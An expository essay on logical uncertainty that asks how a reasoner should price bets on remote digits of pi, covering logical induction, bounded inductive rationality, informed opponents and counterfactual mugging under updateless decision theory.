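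Pseudorandomness is an assumption for both sequences. A proof of it would also show that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory can't be solved in a polynomial number of steps. A machine can find a single digit with very little memory, so if every problem solvable with polynomial memory could be solved in a polynomial number of steps, the digit at place 10^n could be found that quickly too.

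A proof that pi is normal would not be enough to justify the 10 percent. If you change the digits of any normal number at places 10, 100, 1,000 and so on to 7s, the result is still normal, because these places are too sparse to affect the long-run frequencies. Yet every claim in the sequence is true of the new number. There is also little direct evidence about pi, since the current record computation covers only the first 14 members of the sequence. The case for 10 percent rests mainly on the lack of any known connection between pi's digits and powers of ten.

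### One digit on one day

Even if the assumption is correct, the theorem guarantees a price near 10 cents only in the long run. For any margin, such as 1 cent, there is a day after which the price of each new ticket stays within that margin of 10 cents. The theorem doesn't specify that day, which could easily come after day 100, the day of the ticket on the googolth digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no computable rule can give, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above 99 cents. A computer could use such a rule to determine which sentences are provable, which is known to be impossible.

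Another of their theorems does more to undermine any conclusion about a single digit. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor after any change to its prices on a finite number of days. One could set every price to zero on day 100, so that the reasoner gave no credence to any of the ten possible digits at place 10^100. Traders would profit that day, but only by a limited amount. The criterion therefore places no constraint on the credence a reasoner should have in this digit on that day.

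The theorem supports a policy for pricing tickets like these. Someone who keeps pricing them at 15 cents will lose money without limit to a simple and patient opponent, but someone who settles on 10 cents won't. Applying this policy to the googolth digit requires an extra principle, that a sensible person prices a single ticket in the way that works for the whole sequence. This principle seems reasonable, but it isn't part of the mathematics.

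Reaching the right number is not very impressive in itself, since, as the 2015 paper points out, a programmer could pass its test by writing the answer into the program. Logical induction is attractive because its definition contains no information about pi. The same criterion that leads to 10 percent for pseudorandom digits also makes the prices of the ten tickets add up to 100 percent and, in the limit, makes all prices coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

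### Harder cases than a digit

Another participant on LessWrong objected that an unknown digit is the easy case, and that the real problem is to define a credence that P = NP given that the trillionth digit of pi is odd. (P = NP is the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) The trillionth digit is 2, so a coherent reasoner gives the condition a credence of 0. The usual formula divides the credence that both claims are true by the credence in the condition, which here gives 0/0.

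A reasoner who hasn't looked up the digit can still use the formula. Suppose it has a credence of 0.02 that P = NP and 0.5 that the digit is odd. If it sees no connection between the two claims, its credence that both are true is 0.01, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.02 again. The hard part is deciding when two mathematical facts are connected, and how strongly. Garrabrant and colleagues give a more realistic example. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed bound, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident of the conjecture, but it wasn't clear by how much. There is no long list of similar conjectures from which to calculate a frequency.

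Logical induction helps with part of this. It assigns a probability to every compound sentence, so we can calculate a conditional credence on any day when the condition's probability is above zero. These conditional credences also satisfy the logical induction criterion if we add the condition to the list of theorems. But if the condition is false, the list will eventually contradict itself. No assignment of true and false will then fit the list, so no trader can count as exploiting the market, and any probabilities satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the case of impossible suppositions as "interesting but unclear".

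The objection is right that the digit leaves out most of what makes mathematical uncertainty difficult. That also makes it a useful example, because it separates the question of frequency from the question of which facts bear on one another. The participant who raised the objection was interested in decision theory, where the goal may be for a program to cooperate with another only if the other will cooperate too. The program can't always run the other one to find out, and a count of similar programs may not help much.

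## Whether the reasoner may bet on the digit

Suppose a reasoner has set a price of 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7. Before trading, it could still compute the digit or decline to trade. Savage wanted a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking, and for a single ticket it is easy to work out whether computing the digit is worth that effort.

### What knowing the digit is worth

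Someone offers to trade one ticket at 10 cents and lets the reasoner choose whether to buy or sell. Without computing the digit, the reasoner expects to break even either way. If it knew the digit, it would buy when the digit is a 7, gaining 90 cents, and sell when it isn't, gaining 10 cents. By its own credences, it would expect to gain

0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 cents.

Computing the digit before betting is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 18 cents. A laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit for far less, so the reasoner should do so, but no amount of money is enough to compute the digit at place 10^100.

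The value of knowing the digit depends on the terms of the bet. If the ticket pays $1 million, it is $180,000. For a $1 ticket, it is 9 cents if the reasoner may only buy. It is also 9 cents if the reasoner may buy or sell but the price is 5 cents. At that price, the reasoner would buy without computing anything and expect to gain 5 cents, and knowing the digit would raise the expected gain to 14 cents.

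The calculation compares a case where the digit is a 7 with a case where it isn't, although one of these is impossible. LessWrong's page on logical uncertainty shows how this can go wrong. A bettor gives a credence of 0.5 to the googolth digit being odd and 0.5 to it being even. One of these claims is false, and in standard logic a mathematical falsehood implies anything, including that the bettor will win $1 billion. The bet then seems to be worth at least $500 million. To avoid this, the bettor has to take the payoffs from the terms of the ticket and ignore whatever else follows from the impossible case. This is easy for a ticket because its terms cover both cases.

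### Deciding whether to compute

The reasoner has to know how much computing the digit costs before comparing that cost with 18 cents. The comparison is obvious for places 87,653 and 10^100, but for place 10 billion the reasoner might have to look up running times and the price of renting a machine. Looking these up takes effort too, which leads to the regress that Savage may have feared. If every piece of thinking needs an earlier one to justify it, the reasoner can never start.

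Knowing the digit is worth only 18 cents, so no plan that is sure to cost more is worth adopting. But many plans cost less, and choosing the best of them itself takes thought. At some point the reasoner has to follow a rule without having checked that it is the best one.

One proposal is to have a designer choose the rule for the agent. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian look for the best program among those that a given machine can run. A designer might settle on a program that computes any digit up to place one billion and prices all later ones at 10 cents. The program then never has to determine whether to compute a digit. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that this moves the decision from the agent to its designer, and that designing such a program is hard in general. The approach is sensible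 when the designer has much more time than the program, but the designer still faces the regress.

### An opponent who has done the calculation

If a reasoner lets its opponent choose whether to buy or sell at 10 cents, an opponent who has computed the digit will always take the winning side. The reasoner's expected loss is then the same 18 cents, which is what the calculation was worth to the opponent.

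In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) question the assumption that a reasoner would accept bets from a bookie who knows more. They add that computation makes the difference between what the two sides know less clear, because inferences are easier or harder rather than simply known or unknown. An opponent may have a faster computer but no information that the reasoner lacks.

An offer to trade is therefore evidence about the digit. Suppose the reasoner meets 1,000 opponents, each with a ticket on a different digit. A hundred of them have computed their digit, and the other 900 buy or sell at random. About 10 of the informed opponents will want to buy, all of them on 7s. About 450 of the others will want to buy, 45 of them on 7s. So 55 of the 460 buyers, or about 12 percent, want a winning ticket, and the reasoner should charge at least 12 cents. Similarly, it should pay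 a seller no more than about 8 cents. If half of the opponents were informed, the prices would be 25 cents and 3.6 cents, and if all of them were informed, no price would be safe.

The reasoner's credence can still be 10 percent before anyone offers a bet. But a credence is a fair price for a bet only when the other side is no better informed.

An opponent also has to pay to compute the digit. The digit at place 400 trillion lies beyond the present record, and a record run takes months, so nobody would compute it just to win a $1 ticket. If the run cost $90,000, the ticket would have to pay more than $500,000 to make the calculation worthwhile. The danger comes from an opponent who already has the digit for some other reason or can spread the cost over many bets. Against anyone else, a small bet on an unpublished digit is about as safe as a bet on a coin toss.

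Hacking observed that a bet pays only when someone finds out the answer. Nobody will find the googolth digit, so anyone who sells a ticket on it for 10 cents keeps the 10 cents. The digit at place 400 trillion is better to bet on because the next record computation of pi could settle it. A stranger eager to buy a large ticket on the googolth digit either hasn't thought about settlement or knows a way to compute the digit, and the seller should want to know which.

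### Why a logical inductor doesn't settle the choice

*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as "one answer" to how a reasoner should assign probabilities to unproved statements, but logical induction gives little help with deciding which statements to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties one might want in such a reasoner, and their algorithm has the first 12. It lacks the fifteenth, decision rationality, which they trace to Savage's request. A reasoner with this property would concentrate on the claims that matter to a decision and refine its probabilities only until the right choice was clear.

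Their algorithm has no step for selecting which questions to work on. It works through its traders in the same way whether the reasoner has been offered a $1 ticket, a $1 million ticket or no ticket. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory also provides no effective estimates of how much computation the reasoner will need for a task. Without such an estimate, the reasoner can't weigh the computation against the 18 cents.

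Oesterheld and colleagues report that, for reasons Garrabrant identified in 2017, it does not work to take the market's prices as given and choose the option with the highest expected payoff. To choose between options, the reasoner needs credences about what would happen if it took each one, including those it will not take. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore start from choices and rewards instead of credences.

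### Learning which bets to take

Oesterheld and colleagues consider a choice between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Under Bayesian decision theory, the reasoner should compute the digit. They have a strong intuition that a limited reasoner should take the 0.6 if it can't predict the digit better than chance.

Their theory covers an endless series of such choices. In round t, the reasoner picks an option, estimates its reward as e_t and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are rules that recommend an option and promise a reward h_t. The list might contain every rule that a computer can work out within a certain time. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

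1. It does not overestimate. The average of e_t − r_t over all rounds so far must end up no higher than zero, apart from an error that vanishes.
2. It covers every hypothesis on the list. If a hypothesis promises more than the reasoner's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the reasoner must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of r_t − h_t over the tests, must fall without limit across the rounds in which the reasoner rejects it.

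In short, the reasoner may ignore an attractive promise only if it has tried the hypothesis and found that it doesn't deliver.

In the case of pi, suppose that in each round the reasoner can take either a sure amount x or the next digit in a sequence of remote binary digits, at places 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly x. Since the sure amount always earns x, the reasoner's estimate can be below x in only finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the reasoner can't predict the digits, the tests earn 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis's record rises. The reasoner's estimate therefore has to reach 0.49, and the same argument works for 0.499 and 0.4999.

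In the long run, then, the estimate must be at least x and at least one half. Since the reasoner may not overestimate, it must earn that much on average. A reasoner that can't predict the digits can do this only by taking the digit when x is below one half and the sure amount when x is above it, in all but a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. By the same argument, the dividing line for decimal tickets on a 7 is 10 cents.

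The theory also handles an informed opponent well. Suppose he has computed every digit and offers only losing tickets at 10 cents. A hypothesis that recommends keeping the 10 cents, and promises 10 cents, is always right. The reasoner must therefore end up averaging 10 cents a round, so it almost always refuses, without needing to know why the tickets lose. A reasoner that always bought at 10 cents would lose every round.

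Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such a reasoner can be built by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth. A small allowance lets them bid again from time to time, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero. The procedure takes only slightly longer to run than the slowest hypotheses on the list.

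The guarantee holds only in the long run, as it does for logical induction. The reasoner needn't bet sensibly on remote digits at the start, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could in practice give us the odds to accept on an open conjecture. Their reasoner also considers only the reward in the current round, with no deduction for computing. The theory limits how long hypotheses may take, but it doesn't settle whether a particular calculation is worth doing for 18 cents.

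The reasoner also has to receive its rewards. If the rounds use the digits at places 2, 4, 8 and so on, the digits computed so far would settle the first 49 rounds, and the sequence doesn't pass place 10^100 until round 333. And the argument assumes that the digits are pseudorandom. Oesterheld and colleagues know of no result on whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

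### The digit as a logical coin

Another problem arises when the reasoner already knows the digit. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced it with an ordinary coin. Omega, an honest being who can predict your decisions, tells you it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would pay after tails. You hadn't heard of the arrangement before the toss.

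Paying gains you nothing now. Before the toss, however, being someone who pays was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Later that year, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, an even number, so Omega asks for $100. Omega says that if the digit had been odd, it would have given $10,000 to someone who would pay when the digit is even. Nesov treated the digit the same way as the coin.

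*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives a good argument for paying. A simple program can't compute the millionth digit, but it has to write a more powerful program that will face Omega. Telling that program to pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Anyone willing to bet on an unknown digit would accept. The powerful program should therefore pay, even if it can compute the digit as easily as 2 + 2.

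*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) concludes that a program should pay in Omega's game but should still compute the digit when offered a straight bet. Computing the digit before a straight bet is worth $50, because it avoids a $100 loss half the time. In Omega's game, a program that refuses to pay whenever it finds an even digit also never receives the $10,000, so acting on the calculation costs it an expected $4,950, as judged before the digit is computed.

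The case for refusing is that the digit could not have been odd, so Omega could never have paid, and it is hard to define what Omega is predicting. In Nesov's version, Omega finds the step where your program tests whether the digit is odd, reverses the result, and runs the altered program. A commenter replied that there is no objective answer to what you would do if a digit were different, because it depends on how Omega makes the alteration. One could equally ask what you would do if 0 were odd. Omega could instead tell the program a false digit and see what it does, but a program that could check the digit would notice.

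A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that a logical coin must be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent, since nobody would have agreed in advance to pay on condition that 1 = 1. The argument from the simple program likewise works only because the program once couldn't compute the digit.

Omega might also know the digits beforehand and choose an even one to make sure of collecting $100. Nesov stipulated that Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. Without that stipulation, the offer is evidence about the digit, as an offer from an informed bookmaker would be. If Omega picks the place at random, about half of the possible places have odd digits, and the case for paying is nearly as good as with a coin.

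Someone who bets on a digit of pi and loses should pay because they agreed to. A commenter on LessWrong described any bet as a kind of counterfactual mugging, because you agree to pay in one outcome in return for being paid in the other. But unlike the person in a counterfactual mugging, a bettor has actually made that agreement, so justifying the debt doesn't require a theory of what would have happened if the digit had been different.

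### Which earlier ignorance counts

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, you do whatever you would have wanted to commit to before learning what you now know. With a coin, the natural starting point is just before the toss, but with a digit of pi it could be before you computed the digit, before you learned how to compute it or before you had heard of pi. According to *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the difficulty is that the reasoner should be ignorant enough to pay, but not so ignorant that it misses the structure of the problem and acts at random.

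Going back to the reasoner's earliest credences is a bad choice. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early credences can be almost anything, so commitments based on them would be arbitrary. They illustrate what a better rule might look like with a coin of unknown bias, which you first watch being tossed for practice. Omega then asks for $10 if the coin lands heads and pays $100 if it lands tails. If Omega bases its payment only on what you would do after the practice tosses you saw, you should use those tosses to estimate the probability of heads, and pay if it is less than 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay regardless of which ones you saw.

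So the information you should use depends on what Omega holds fixed. Demski and colleagues want to treat calculations the same way, but they concede that it isn't clear what counts as an observation when a reasoner has only thought for longer. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* proposes that recognising a logical fact is itself an experience, like seeing how a coin landed. The moment before recognition would then be the starting point, but this doesn't explain why the reasoner's judgment at that moment should override its later judgments.

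Abram Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) challenges the case for paying by repeating the game. Omega returns every week forever and uses the same binary digit of pi each time. Updateless decision theory recommends paying every week. Demski suspects that many people who would pay at first would feel foolish by the hundredth week, and considers a rule that a reasoner should eventually take account of every fact it learns. LessWrong's page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities "without fully updating on evidence", but doesn't specify which changes to allow.

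Readers of the post, titled *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* on LessWrong, disagreed about the example. One saw no real difference between weekly demands and a single demand for a recurring payment. Another would pay every time for a coin but leaned towards never paying for a digit, because a world with a different digit would be inconsistent with other things we observe. A third wondered whether to stop paying on the day you would have learned the digit if Omega had never appeared. This rule gives a definite answer in many cases. Someone about to look up the 10,000th digit would soon stop paying, but someone asked about the googolth digit would pay forever because they would never have learned it.
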